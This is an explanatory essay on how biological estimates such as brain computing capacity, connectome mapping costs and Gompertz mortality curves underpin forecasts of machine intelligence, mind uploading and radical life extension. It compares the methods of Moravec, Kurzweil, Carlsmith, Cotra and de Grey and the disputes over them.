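# Biological assumptions in forecasts of life extension, mind uploading and machine intelligence, and how their errors carry through

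## The three kinds of forecast and the biology they use

Many forecasts of future technology start from biology. Forecasts of when machines will reach human-level intelligence often start from how much the human brain computes. Whole brain emulation is a computer model that behaves like a particular brain because it reproduces that brain's internal workings, and it is commonly called mind uploading when the brain is a person's. Forecasts of when it will arrive start from what such a model has to contain. Forecasts of radical life extension start from how people age and what medicine could do about it. The biology is uncertain in all three cases, which makes the forecast dates uncertain too.

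### One forecast of each kind

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, circulated a draft report estimating the arrival date of transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world on the scale of the industrial revolution. Cotra's colleague Holden Karnofsky, in *Forecasting transformative AI*, summarises the result as a more than 10% chance by 2036, about 50% by 2055 and about 80% by 2100. The draft relies on biological anchors, quantities from biology that help to estimate how much computing a machine mind will need. The main anchor is the size of the human brain in computing terms. Cotra assumed that a transformative system would have to be about ten times as big, to allow for machines being less efficient than brains. Cotra's announcement, *Draft report on AI timelines*, warned that the particular numbers were "very much in flux". Forecasts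 have since moved earlier. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports that by early 2026 prediction markets and models built on computing trends had their central estimates in the 2030s.

For brain emulation, the physician Max Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026), expects the first human brain model by the late 2040s, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars, provided that somebody first successfully models a brain of under a million neurons. Schons says this date could be off by 20 to 50 years. The forecast assumes that the model is built from a wiring diagram, the activity of the neurons, some other cell types and chemical systems such as hormones, and the way wiring changes with use. Schons also expects the first models to combine data from many individuals, so the forecast is not a date for uploading a particular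 person. Other estimates are much later. The 173 forecasters who answered Metaculus' *When will the human brain first be successfully emulated in full?* (2019) collectively predict November 2073, and the median neuroscientist surveyed in *What are memories made of?* (Zeleznikow-Johnston, Kendziorra and McKenzie, 2025) said about 2125.

Aubrey de Grey, who founded the LEV Foundation to work on ageing, said in CBN's *The Architect of Longevity* (2026) that there is at least a 50% chance of reaching longevity escape velocity by 2040. At that point, medicine would add at least one year of remaining life expectancy for each year that passes. De Grey assumes that ageing consists of damage that doctors could repair with many treatments given together. The futurist Ray Kurzweil gives an earlier date, 2032, in The News International's *Will aging end by 2032?* (2026). He assumes that computers will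 soon be able to simulate human biology well enough to replace most of the slow work of testing drugs.

### What the forecasts have in common

All of these forecasts combine a requirement, a present level that falls short of it, and a rate of progress that closes the gap. If progress compounds steadily, the waiting time is the number of doublings needed to get from the present level to the requirement, multiplied by the time one doubling takes.

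| Forecast | Requirement | Present level | Source of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine intelligence (Cotra) | Computing to train a model ten times the brain's size | What AI developers can afford | Cheaper hardware, better software, bigger budgets |
| Brain emulation (Schons) | Wiring and activity data for a whole human brain | Small brains mapped, larger ones sampled | Better microscopes, automatic tracing, funding |
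| Life extension (Kurzweil) | Twelve months of life gained per year | About five months | Faster discovery of treatments |

Cotra's forecast uses biology only to estimate how much computing is needed, not how fast its price will fall. At the time of Karnofsky's summary, training a model of the required size on the hardest tasks would have cost roughly a million trillion dollars. Karnofsky thought developers might eventually be able to spend a trillion, so engineers would have to cut the price by a factor of a million, or about twenty halvings.

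Emulation has a biological requirement too, but here biology also slows progress. Schons estimates that proofreading the map of one rodent neuron costs about $1,000, and that a human wiring diagram would have to cost about one cent per neuron to total a billion dollars. Software can achieve much of that reduction, but other steps involve handling tissue, and chemistry and physics determine how long those take.

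Forecasts of life extension use biology mainly to estimate how much life medicine adds now and how fast that amount can grow. Kurzweil's requirement of twelve months a year follows from the definition of escape velocity, so no experiment could change it. To get from five months to twelve in six years, the yearly gain would have to grow by about 16% a year. De Grey disagrees with Kurzweil about the starting point, saying that lifespan, measured where people live longest, is hardly increasing at present. De Grey's own forecast also uses biology to set the requirement, since it depends on how many kinds of damage there are to repair.

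### Neurons, synapses and spikes

Neurons are the brain's main signalling cells. A neuron receives signals mostly on its dendrites, which are branches that spread from the cell. If the incoming signals excite it enough, it fires a spike, a brief electrical impulse that travels down a long fibre called the axon. The axon carries the spike to the neuron's connections with other neurons, called synapses. A spike that reaches a synapse can cause the release of chemicals called neurotransmitters, which make the receiving neuron more or less likely to fire.

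According to Carlsmith (2020), in *New Report on How Much Computational Power It Takes to Match the Human Brain*, the brain has roughly 10^11 neurons and 10^14 to 10^15 synapses, and each neuron fires about 0.1 to 1 times per second on average. Multiplying synapses by firing rate gives 10^13 to 10^15 spike arrivals at synapses per second. Carlsmith calls each arrival a "spike through synapse", and most estimates of the brain's computing are based on counting these events.

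Neurons make up only about half of the brain's cells. *The uniqueness of the human brain*, a 2024 review, estimates that the brain has 84 billion other cells, most of them glial cells, and that 16 billion of its neurons are in the cerebral cortex, the brain's folded outer layer. Whether glia do much of the brain's information processing matters to anyone who wants to copy a brain. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) lists glia among the details whose importance is unsettled.

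Learning can strengthen or weaken synapses, create new ones, remove old ones, and make neurons easier or harder to excite. In the survey by Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues, 70.5% of participants agreed that long-term memory consists mainly of lasting changes in connections and synaptic strengths rather than molecular details inside cells. Only about one in thirteen of the scientists who received the invitation took part, so the figure is a rough guide to opinion in the field. If the majority is right, a map of connections and their strengths holds most of what a person remembers.

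### Operations, running and training

Forecasters usually compare brains with computers in floating-point operations, or FLOPs. One FLOP is a single addition, subtraction, multiplication or division of two numbers stored in a form like scientific notation. FLOP/s is the number of operations per second. A V100, a graphics chip that cost about $10,000 in 2020, performs up to 10^14 FLOP/s. The Fugaku supercomputer, which cost about $1 billion, performs roughly 4 × 10^17 FLOP/s. Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that 10^15 FLOP/s would be enough to do what the brain does, given the right software.

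Forecasters measure the computing needed to run a system as a rate, in FLOP/s, and the computing needed to train it as a total, in FLOP. Training is the long process of trial and error by which a modern AI system acquires its abilities, and it can take far more computing than a single use of the trained system. Carlsmith's full report, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (2020), cites ResNet-152, an image-recognition network that needs about 10^10 FLOP to classify one picture but took about 10^19 FLOP to train, a billion times as much.

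Early comparisons of computers with brains, such as those of Hans Moravec and Kurzweil, concentrated on when hardware would match the brain's running speed. Cotra asked about training instead. Her estimate depends on the brain's speed, but also on how many attempts a system must make at a task before it learns and how long each attempt lasts. Neuroscience does not supply those last two numbers, so the "biological" requirement in her forecast is only partly biological. Karnofsky reports that technical reviewers found this part of the analysis the most contentious.

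### Death rates and lifespans

In 1825 the actuary Benjamin Gompertz noticed that adult death rates rise exponentially with age. The Gompertz law puts this in two numbers:

death rate = a × exp(b × age)

Baseline mortality, a, sets the overall level of death rates, and the Gompertz slope, b, sets how steeply they rise with age. In *A unifying theory of aging and mortality*, Flietner, Heidergott and colleagues (2025) fitted a ≈ 5.8 × 10^-5 and b ≈ 0.085 per year for US men in 2010–2019. With those values, the death rate doubles about every eight years, from roughly 0.17% a year at 40 to 0.95% at 60 and 5.2% at 80. The Gompertz law fits well from about age 40 onwards. Below that age, actual death rates are higher than the formula predicts, because infants die of illnesses that adults survive, and young men die from risk-taking, suicide and war.

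The median age at death is much more sensitive to b than to a. On the fitted curve, the median man dies at about 81. Halving a, which halves the risk of death at every age, raises the median to about 90. Cutting b by just a tenth raises it to about 89. A treatment that slightly slowed the rise in risk with age would therefore add almost as many years to the median as one that prevented half of all deaths at every age.

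Several kinds of molecular damage build up roughly linearly with age, while mortality rises exponentially. Flietner and colleagues reconcile the two with a model in which the body is a network of health indicators. An indicator is more likely to fail when its neighbours have failed, and death comes when two central indicators are both damaged. Whether or not this model is right, anyone who forecasts longer lives from less damage also needs a premise about how damage leads to death.

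Life expectancy also comes in two versions. Period life expectancy is what the average length of life would be if one year's death rates lasted forever. Cohort life expectancy is the average length of life of people born in a given year, which nobody knows for certain until they have all died. It is higher than the period figure for that year if death rates keep falling during their lives.

In the US Social Security Administration's period life table, as reported in 24 Kanal's *Футуролог каже, що вже скоро тривалість життя зростатиме швидше, ніж ми старіємо*, a Ukrainian news article, a man of 60 has an average of 21.79 years left and a man of 61 has 21.04. A man who lives through that year loses only nine months of remaining life expectancy, even without medical progress, because the average at 61 leaves out the men who died at 60. Anybody who counts the months that medicine "gives back"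 therefore needs to specify whether they are counting against the twelve months lived or the nine months of expectancy lost.

Average lifespan can rise a great deal while the longest lives stay the same length. If one baby in five died at birth and everyone else died at 80, the average would be 64. Saving those babies would raise it to 80, but nobody would live past 80. Maximum lifespan, the age of the oldest person on record, depends partly on how many people have lived. The Gompertz formula contains no age at which death becomes certain. If the curve for US men held up to age 120, about one in 94 million would reach that age, so a larger population would tend to set a higher record even if nobody aged more slowly. Data beyond age 100 are too unreliable to support the one-in-94-million figure.

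### How a biological premise can fail

The simplest error is a wrong number. Textbooks give the human brain 86 billion neurons, and Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, traced the figure to four male brains. That sample is so small that the average could lie anywhere from 73 to 99 billion. A second team used the same technique on five elderly women and got results that imply 61 to 73 billion, and nobody has a convincing explanation for the difference. The full range of 61 to 99 billion spans less than a factor of two, whereas the synapse count and the firing rate are each uncertain by a factor of ten. Cotra made some allowance for such errors. The research organisation Epoch AI notes that the draft reserved 10% of its probability for the case in which every anchor is far too low.

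A number can also be accurate and measure the wrong thing. Carlsmith compares the brain to an old steel bridge. Someone who wants to build a new bridge out of bricks can work out how many would be enough, though the smallest workable number may be far lower, and there is no clear answer to how many bricks the steel bridge is "equal" to. Schons makes a related point with aeroplanes, which fly without a bird's feathers or muscles. Life expectancy has a similar weakness as a measure of ageing. Gerontologists quoted in Ynetnews' *‘By 2032, we will defeat aging’* (2026) attribute the large gains of the twentieth century mainly to vaccines, antibiotics, sanitation and fewer infant deaths, so a forecaster who extends that trend is extending progress against early death. De Grey also rejects lifespan as the measure. He argues that if repair works only once most of the treatments are in place, lifespan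 will barely change until then, so one should count the treatments under development instead. He may be right, but lifespan data could then not count against the forecast until most of the treatments were in place.

Finally, a premise may be correct about a quantity that is not the bottleneck. Schons estimates that a single 1980s computer chip could run about 2,000 simple model neurons. The worm *C. elegans* has about 300, yet there is still no good emulation of it. Researchers lack the data to set each model neuron's parameters, because the best recordings cover about half of the worm's neurons for a few minutes. Hardware does matter for mammal-sized brains, though Zanichelli and colleagues find that memory and the links between chips run short before raw processing speed does. Cotra's forecast could have the same fault, because it treats computing as the bottleneck. Karnofsky concedes that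 arranging enough practice attempts at a task like scientific research might be harder than getting enough computing power, in which case a perfect figure for the brain's FLOP/s would still give the wrong date.

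## The case that the brain's computing capacity can date machine intelligence

The human brain is a physical object of limited size, so if computers can do what it does, a limited amount of computing must be enough to produce human intelligence. Computing has become cheaper at a fairly steady pace for more than a century, so anyone who can estimate how much computing the brain's work takes can estimate when that much will be affordable. The roboticist Hans Moravec began making this argument in the 1970s. Kurzweil and Carlsmith later produced different figures for the brain's computing capacity, and Cotra used such figures to estimate how much computing it would take to train a machine rather than run one.

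### Moravec's scaling from the retina

The retina is a thin sheet of nerve tissue at the back of the eye that carries out the first stage of seeing. Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, used it as an exchange rate between nerve tissue and computing, because engineers had already written programs that did a similar job. About a million fibres leave the human retina. Each one signals edges or movement in its own patch of the image, and the retina handles about ten whole images a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 computer instructions for one such detection. Matching the retina therefore takes

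1,000,000 detections × 10 per second × 100 instructions = 10^9 instructions per second.

The brain has about 100,000 times the retina's volume, so at the same rate Moravec put the whole brain at 10^14 instructions per second, or 100 million MIPS (million instructions per second). That is only 1,000 instructions per second for each neuron, which he admitted was probably too few to simulate a real one. He was estimating what an efficient program would need to do the work of a group of about a thousand neurons without copying the cells.

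Moravec offered two checks on the estimate of the brain's computing power. The first was IBM's chess computer Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997. It did the equivalent of 3 million MIPS when playing chess, about a thirtieth of the estimate for a brain, and Moravec thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply about that fraction of his brainpower to chess. The second check was memory. If each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses stores about one byte, the brain holds 100 million megabytes. Computers have usually had about one megabyte for each MIPS, so that much memory would correspond to about 100 million MIPS. Neither check is strong, since nobody had measured how much of his brainpower Kasparov could apply to chess, and the one byte was a guess.

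The choice to scale by volume matters more. In *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper*, a discussion that also included Hanson (1998), the neuroscientist Anders Sandberg pointed out that the brain has only 1,000 to 10,000 times as many neurons as the retina. Scaling by neurons would give 10^12 to 10^13 instructions per second. But Sandberg also counted the signals passing between small columns of cells in the cortex, and got 10^16. Moravec defended volume by arguing that one large neuron with thousands of synapses can do the work of many small ones. He accepted that the retina might be unusually dense or sparse in computing, and that his estimate could therefore be too high or too low.

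Moravec asked when 100 million MIPS would cost about $1,000, and his answer was the 2020s. He thought a supercomputer would reach that power much sooner, but that nobody would use a machine worth tens of millions of dollars to do one person's work. The computing available for a given price had doubled every two years after the Second World War, every 18 months in the 1980s and every 12 months in the late 1990s. When Moravec wrote *Rise of the Robots*, a new $1,600 Apple laptop could do over 500 MIPS. Getting from there to 100 million takes nearly 18 doublings. Counting from 1999, when the laptop came out, that would take until about 2034 with a doubling every two years, 2025 with one every 18 months and 2017 with one every 12 months.

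Moravec also needed a reason to think software would keep up. His evidence was that robots had become more capable as their computers became more powerful. A robot could follow a white line with 1 MIPS and a road with 100 MIPS. Between 1960 and 1990, the typical AI researcher's computer stayed at about 1 MIPS because the field bought cheaper machines instead of faster ones, and he blamed this lack of computing power for the slow progress of those decades. Chess programmers had access to much bigger computers, and their programs kept improving.

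Robin Hanson replied that Moravec had picked his examples from fields where everyone knew that computing was scarce. Other researchers had avoided those fields and worked on problems where they thought the machines lacked knowledge. Moravec's robot examples cannot show that faster computers would help with those problems. Moravec conceded that other bottlenecks would appear if somebody suddenly gave a few researchers enormous computers, but he called computing "the pacing factor for AI" under the conditions of the time. He added that evolution had produced intelligence in no more than about 10^18 survival experiments, so a feasible amount of trial and error should be enough for engineers too.

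In the same discussion, Moravec offered a simple model in which the cost of computing halves every year. In this model, giving each researcher eight times as much computing brings human-level AI forward by only three years. Likewise, underestimating the brain's computing capacity by a factor of eight makes the forecast only three years too early, provided that computing is what limits AI.

### What Moravec predicted

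Some critics remember Moravec for a failed forecast. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2021), in *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, attacked the whole method in an imaginary dialogue that begins in 1988. The Moravec character presents his book *Mind Children* and projects strong AI "in 2010 or thereabouts". The blogger Scott Alexander repeated the date in *Biological Anchors*, a long review of Cotra's work and Yudkowsky's reply to it.

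The AI researcher Paul Christiano, commenting under Yudkowsky's dialogue, called this a misreading. He traced it to a forecast about hardware, in which Moravec projects that $10 million supercomputers would reach 10^13 operations per second before 2010 and that $1,000 personal computers would do so by 2030. Another commenter, Daniel Kokotajlo, pointed to a heading in Moravec's book that reads "human equivalence in 40 years", which would be 2028, and to a passage in which Moravec seems to predict that machines will overtake people in every important way within 50 years. Yudkowsky, replying to a related defence, suggested that Moravec might have revised the argument between 1988 and 1998, after seeing the earlier prediction look less likely.

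Moravec had already published his own history of his forecasts. The dates and figures below come from Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*.

| When he made the estimate | Computing needed (operations per second) | Machine he had in mind | When it would be ready |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1974 | 10^12 | A special project on the scale of the Apollo programme | In about ten years |
| Late 1970s | 10^12 | A supercomputer, with an effort like that of the weapons laboratories | In about 20 years |
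| Mid-1980s | 10^13 | A $10,000 computer | About 2020 or 2030 |
| Late 1990s | 10^14 | A $1,000 personal computer | About 2030 |

By the mid-1980s, Moravec had stopped expecting anybody to pay for an AI supercomputer. The 2010 date is therefore for a machine he did not think AI researchers would get, so Christiano's reading fits the evidence better than Yudkowsky's. Yudkowsky's reading is somewhat understandable, because Moravec introduces this history as a list of his expectations for human-level robotic intelligence but then mostly gives dates for hardware. In *Rise of the Robots*, he more cautiously expected robots to start rivalling human intelligence by 2050.

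The table also shows that the requirement rose a hundredfold between the 1970s and the 1990s. The last tenfold rise barely changed the predicted date, because Moravec found that the price of computing had begun to fall faster.

### Kurzweil's figures

Kurzweil's estimate of the computing needed to match the brain was a hundred times higher than Moravec's, but he predicted an earlier date. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, an appendix to his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, he puts the brain at 10^16 calculations per second. He expects $1,000 to buy that much computing around 2023, and one cent to buy it around 2037. For the price to fall that far in 14 years, it would have to halve about every ten months, which is faster than the best rate Moravec had seen.

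In Edge's *The Singularity*, Kurzweil estimates that the brain performs 20 million billion calculations per second and stresses that its hundred trillion connections all work at the same time. That is 200 calculations per second for each connection. Carlsmith later used average firing rates of 0.1 to 1 spikes per second, so much of the gap between their estimates comes from how active they assume the average synapse is.

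Kurzweil said that most observers accepted the hardware forecast and that software was more controversial. He expected engineers to design the software largely by finding out how the brain works. According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), he predicts an AI that can do everything a human can in 2029. That is six years after he expects the hardware to become cheap. He defends such extrapolations with his "law of accelerating returns", which claims that technological progress is exponential. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, Kurzweil (2001) argues that people misjudge the future because they expect it to resemble the present.

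His other famous date, 2045, is for the "Singularity", when he expects people to have multiplied their intelligence a billionfold by merging with machines. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs the calculation. In the early 2030s, $1,000 buys 10^17 calculations per second and the world spends a trillion dollars a year on computing. Each year's new computers can then do at least 10^26 calculations per second, as many as ten billion human brains. By the mid-2040s, a year's production is a billion times larger than that. A tenfold error in the figure for one brain would make little difference to a forecast with a billionfold surplus. The forecast depends much more on whether the price of computing keeps falling that fast.

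### Carlsmith's four methods

Carlsmith's 2020 investigation for Open Philanthropy was much more thorough. He consulted more than 30 experts and tried four ways of estimating how many FLOP/s would be enough to perform any cognitive task the brain can, given the right software.

He relied most on what he calls the mechanistic method, which involves adding up the computing needed to model the brain's working parts. The difficulty is deciding how much detail to include. Carlsmith argues that a process inside a cell can affect what a person does only if it changes the signals that the cell sends to other cells. A model that receives the same signals and sends the same ones can therefore leave out most of the cell's chemistry. The main estimate goes as follows:

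10^14 to 10^15 synapses × 0.1 to 1 spikes per second × 1 to 100 FLOP per spike through synapse = 10^13 to 10^17 FLOP/s

One FLOP is enough for a simple model in which each arriving spike adds a certain amount to the receiving neuron's excitation. The allowance of up to 100 FLOPs is for possible complications. Carlsmith also checked the total against the number of neurons. It gives each of the 10^11 neurons 100 to 1,000,000 FLOP/s. The upper figure is enough to run a simple Hodgkin–Huxley model, a set of equations for the electrical currents across a neuron's membrane, which Carlsmith expects many computational neuroscientists to consider more detailed than necessary.

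The budget also has to cover learning, which Carlsmith calls a significant source of uncertainty. He thinks learning probably fits, partly because some of the changes involved happen slowly. He expects other forms of signalling, such as those that use glial cells or local electric fields, to add little to the total even if some of them matter. Compared with spikes, each is slower, less precise, less common or less clearly involved in performing tasks.

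The true requirement could lie outside the range. Some deep-network models of single neurons could imply 10^21 FLOP/s for the brain. The requirement could also be lower than the range, because many neurons may duplicate each other's work and evolution had to build the brain from slow parts within tight limits on space and energy. Carlsmith finds the arguments for a lower number more convincing, though he notes that it is generally easier to show that an amount is enough than to show that less would not be enough.

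The functional method is a more general version of Moravec's. It starts from a part of the brain whose task a computer can already do, and scales up. Carlsmith considered scaling factors from 10^3 to 10^6 between the retina and the brain, depending on whether they are compared by neurons, synapses, volume, mass or energy. With Moravec's 10^9 calculations per second for the retina, these give 10^12 to 10^15 for the brain. But the retina does more than detect edges and movement; it can also anticipate motion and adapt to different levels of light, for example. Newer neural networks that predict the retina's output more fully seem to need 10^13 to 10^14 FLOP/s, which would mean 10^16 to 10^20 for the brain. Those networks may be inefficient, so Carlsmith treats them as only weak evidence that the mechanistic range is too low.

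He also applied the method to the visual cortex. An efficient image-recognition network uses about 10^9 FLOP per picture, and people can recognise about ten pictures a second, so matching that rate takes 10^10 FLOP/s. The visual cortex contains roughly 1% to 10% of the brain's neurons, and scaling up by that share gives 10^11 to 10^12 FLOP/s for the whole brain. This is a low starting figure, because the visual cortex does much more than classify pictures, and the networks did not fully match people at that task.

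The limit method uses physics to set a ceiling on the FLOP/s required. Landauer's principle gives the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information, which is about 3 × 10^-21 joules at body temperature. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can erase at most about 7 × 10^21 bits per second. If a computer needs no more than one FLOP for every bit the brain erases, the ceiling is about 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s. That condition is an assumption about how brains process information, and Carlsmith does not consider the method airtight.

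The communication method uses the rate at which signals travel around the brain as evidence of how much the brain can compute. Carlsmith discusses the method only briefly, hoping others will develop it, and does not check the estimates.

He concludes that 10^15 FLOP/s is more likely than not to be enough, and that there is less than a 10% chance that the task requires more than 10^21. He also suspects that the experts who agreed to talk to him were more sympathetic than average to low figures. The 10^15 figure is an amount that should suffice, not the minimum or the brain's "equivalent". It is still useful to a forecaster, because once computers reach a sufficient speed, a shortage of processing speed can no longer explain why they fail to match people, though they may still lack memory, fast enough connections or the right software.

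### From running a brain to training one

Cotra's report addresses the problem of software by assuming that developers can produce it with enough computing. A neural network, the type of program behind most modern AI, starts with random settings, which training improves. If enough training can produce the abilities of a human mind, the work of developing the software can be measured by the number of FLOP the training requires.

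*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) starts with a central estimate of 10^15 FLOP/s for the brain and raises it tenfold, to 10^16, to allow for the machine's lower efficiency. Alexander's review, *Biological Anchors*, mentions one of the comparisons behind this adjustment, between a program that plays the video game StarCraft and a honeybee's brain. The two use about the same amount of computing, and Cotra found them about equally impressive. Alexander could not see what "impressive" meant there, and the tenfold factor is certainly a rough guess.

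Next, Cotra estimated the number of parameters, the numbers that a network adjusts as it learns. Existing networks performed about 1 to 100 FLOP per parameter each time they ran. To speak, read and react at human speed, a network would have to run about 0.1 to 10 times per second. Cotra settled on about 30 FLOP per second for each parameter, which gives the machine 3 × 10^14 parameters, close to the number of synapses in the brain.

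The training requirement then follows from a formula:

training FLOP = F × H × K × P^α

F is the computing the model uses for each second of its experience, and P is its number of parameters. K × P^α is the number of practice attempts it needs, and Cotra estimated from earlier AI systems that K is about 1,700 and α about 0.8. H is the effective horizon, the number of seconds of experience it takes to tell whether a small change has made the model better or worse. This is almost immediate for a model that predicts the next word, but might take years for one that is learning to run a company.

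With 3 × 10^14 parameters, the model needs about 6.5 × 10^14 attempts. If each attempt lasts one second, training takes 10^16 FLOP per second × 1 second × 6.5 × 10^14 attempts, or about 6.5 × 10^30 FLOP. If each attempt lasts a year, training takes about 30 million times as much computation. Cotra used probability distributions instead of single values, and her medians differ from the results of this simple multiplication by up to a factor of about twenty.

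She called the horizon her biggest source of uncertainty. Her argument for a long horizon starts from how inefficiently machines learn. AlphaStar, the StarCraft program, practised for the equivalent of 400,000 years, whereas professional players train for a few years. Cotra thought that a transformative system would have to learn new skills about as quickly as people do, and that developers might have to train that ability. Animals evolved it over generations that lasted months or years, so a machine might need training attempts of similar length.

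There are also good reasons to expect a shorter horizon. Human teachers can reward sensible steps without waiting for the final result, and developers can break long tasks into short ones. Games of Dota 2, a team video game, last about 20 minutes, but OpenAI's program learned to play strongly with a horizon of about two minutes. Cotra also tried a simple model in which a fixed share of the training goes to the shortest skills, the same share of the remainder to the next shortest, and so on. With a share of 20%, the effective horizon is 4.4 years, and with 80% it is 15 minutes. She had no evidence to settle which was closer to the truth, so she divided the neural-network estimate into short-, medium- and long-horizon versions.

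Cotra added three estimates that use biology in other ways. One, the lifetime anchor, is the amount of computing that a brain does while a person grows up. At 10^15 FLOP/s for 10^9 seconds, or about 32 years, that is 10^24 FLOP, only about ten times what DeepMind had used to train AlphaStar. Cotra doubted that machines could learn so efficiently, so she raised the median to 10^27 FLOP to allow for worse algorithms, and then to 10^28 after giving less weight to the lowest amounts, which she considered implausible.

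For the genome anchor, Cotra kept the brain's running speed but reduced the number of parameters to 7.5 × 10^8, the number of bytes in the human genome. The idea is that evolution searched among compact sets of instructions for building brains, and that engineers might do the same. Cotra was sceptical. If the idea were right, training a model about a tenth the size of a mouse's brain to learn new video games as fast as a person should have cost only a couple of million dollars, yet nobody had done it. Her neural-network formula put the cost at about $200 million, which would explain why.

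The evolution anchor is the computing done by all nervous systems since the first neurons. *Biological Anchors* estimates that animals with neurons have existed for about 10^16 seconds, with about 10^20 alive at any time and an average of 10^5 FLOP/s each. Most of those animals are tiny worms. The product, 10^41 FLOP, is a rough figure that serves mainly as a very high estimate.

| Anchor | Biological quantity | Median training requirement in 2020 (FLOP) | Cotra's weight |
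|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | Computing by one brain up to age 32 | 10^28 | 5% |
| Neural network, short horizon (about 32 seconds) | The brain's running speed | 10^31 | 20% |
| Neural network, medium horizon (about 9 hours) | The brain's running speed | 3 × 10^34 | 30% |
| Neural network, long horizon (about a year) | The brain's running speed | 10^38 | 15% |
| Genome | The brain's running speed and the size of the genome | 3 × 10^33 | 10% |
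| Evolution | Computing by all nervous systems in history | 10^41 | 10% |

The weights are Cotra's judgements of how plausible each anchor is. They add up to 90% because she reserves 10% for the possibility that all the anchors are too low. The largest median is ten trillion times the smallest. Three versions of the neural-network anchor together have 65% of the weight, and they differ only in the horizon, which does not come from measurements of the brain.

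### When the computing becomes affordable

Cotra then estimated when somebody could pay for each of these amounts. According to *Biological Anchors*, a dollar bought about 10^17 FLOP in 2020, and she expected the price of computing to halve about every 2.5 years. She also expected better algorithms to halve the amount of computing needed every two to three years. The amount needed for image recognition had halved every 16 months, but she thought progress would be slower on a harder and less familiar problem. She expected spending on the largest training run to reach $1 billion in 2025 and then double every two years, up to a limit of about 1% of a country's economic output.

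These trends combine into growth in effective compute, the amount of computing used to train a system multiplied by the gain from better algorithms. Under the medium-horizon anchor, if better algorithms halve the requirement every three years, it falls from 3 × 10^34 FLOP in 2020 to about 10^34 in 2025. By then a dollar buys 4 × 10^17 FLOP, so $1 billion buys 4 × 10^26. The requirement is about 24 million times larger, a gap of between 24 and 25 doublings. Spending adds half a doubling a year, cheaper hardware 0.4 and better algorithms 0.33, for a total of 1.23, which closes the gap in about 20 years, in 2045. The training run would then cost about $1 trillion. That is more than 1% of US output, even after 25 years of 3% growth, so the limit on spending would push the date slightly later.

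Cotra did this for the full range of requirements under every anchor and combined the results using the weights. This gave a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2031, 50% by 2052 and almost 80% by 2100. She also published versions with more cautious and more aggressive assumptions, which *Red-teaming Holden Karnofsky's AI timelines* compares with her best guess. The chance of transformative AI by 2036 was 2% in the cautious version, 18% in the best guess and 45% in the aggressive one. By 2100, the figures were 60%, 80% and 90%. The assumptions therefore affect the probabilities for early dates much more than those for later ones.

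### The method as a bound

All of this assumes that developers will get the software once they have the computing. Carl Shulman, a researcher, defended Cotra's priority on computing in a comment under Yudkowsky's dialogue. He argued that the computing used in AI had grown by many powers of ten, while the number of people working on AI had grown by only a few. More computing also leads to better software, because researchers can run more experiments and because some algorithms work well only on a large scale. On this view, ideas matter, but researchers tend to find them once they have computers big enough to try them on.

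Christiano supported Shulman with results from computer chess. A modern chess program could have won the 1995 computer championship with about a fiftieth of the computing that the winner used, while modern hardware would have cut the cost of winning by far more than a factor of 1,000. However, Christiano noted that the comparison reverses for play at the 2015 level, which the old programs cannot reach on any realistic amount of hardware. Chess therefore supports Shulman only in part, because a new achievement may be impossible without a better program, even on faster computers.

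Karnofsky defends the forecast without claiming that computing is the only obstacle. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, he accepts that developers will almost certainly not build transformative AI the way Cotra modelled, by training one huge system on very long tasks. He expects many narrower systems to improve and gradually combine. He also agrees that a lack of training data could delay transformative AI for a long time, and that a breakthrough in algorithms could bring it much sooner. In *Reply to Eliezer on Biological Anchors*, he complains that Yudkowsky mostly attacks assumptions about AI development that Cotra explicitly does not make.

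Karnofsky uses the method to judge which dates would be surprising. If Cotra's trends hold, by 2060 developers will be able to afford almost any training run anyone has suggested might be necessary, and they will have had 40 years to work on the other obstacles. He therefore puts the chance of transformative AI by then at 50%, and finds it hard to understand anyone who puts it below 25% or above 75%. By 2100 developers could afford to repeat all the computing in the history of animal life, and he puts the chance at two in three. He gives at least a 10% chance by 2036, and would have trouble agreeing with anyone who put it above 50%.

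This use of the method can tolerate an inaccurate figure for the brain, because even a hundredfold error would matter little in a century when computing is on course to pass even the evolution anchor. But it requires the price trends to continue for decades, and it requires money and time to overcome whatever obstacles remain once computing is plentiful. Karnofsky bases his argument that they will on incentives, not biology. The method is also better at estimating the latest likely date than the earliest, because it estimates when developers should have enough computing, and they might succeed with far less. Karnofsky suspected that Cotra's dates were more likely to be too late than too early, mainly because he thought somebody might find a much more efficient approach than brute-force training.

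## The case that a brain can be copied without being understood

Cotra assumed that developers would have to train the software for a machine mind. Whole brain emulation would avoid that step by copying a brain that already works. Anders Sandberg and the philosopher Nick Bostrom set out a plan for making such a copy in *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), which they wrote after a workshop in Oxford in 2007. They argue that engineers could emulate a brain by understanding its parts, without understanding how the whole produces intelligence.

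### Scanning, translating and running

The plan begins with a scan, in which technicians chemically preserve a brain, cut it up and image the pieces under microscopes. The thinnest axons are about 50 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre) wide or less, so the workshop's participants broadly agreed that the scan would need a resolution of 5 × 5 × 50 nanometres. Software then turns the images into a database of parts by tracing the neurons, finding the synapses and estimating properties such as each cell's type. Finally, a computer runs the model by calculating, moment by moment, how each part responds to the others. It also simulates a body and perhaps some surroundings.

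Programmers do something similar when they write an emulator, which lets a new computer run software written for an old one. The emulator reproduces what the old processor did to the contents of its memory, and it works whether or not the programmers understand the software.

Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish between knowing how a piece of the brain is organised and knowing why. Suppose the brain combines the features of an object into one idea by making groups of neurons fire in rhythm. A modeller who had never heard of this theory would still reproduce the rhythm if the model included the properties of neurons that produce it. Engineers would still have to know which details to record, and enough about the brain's behaviour to test the finished model.

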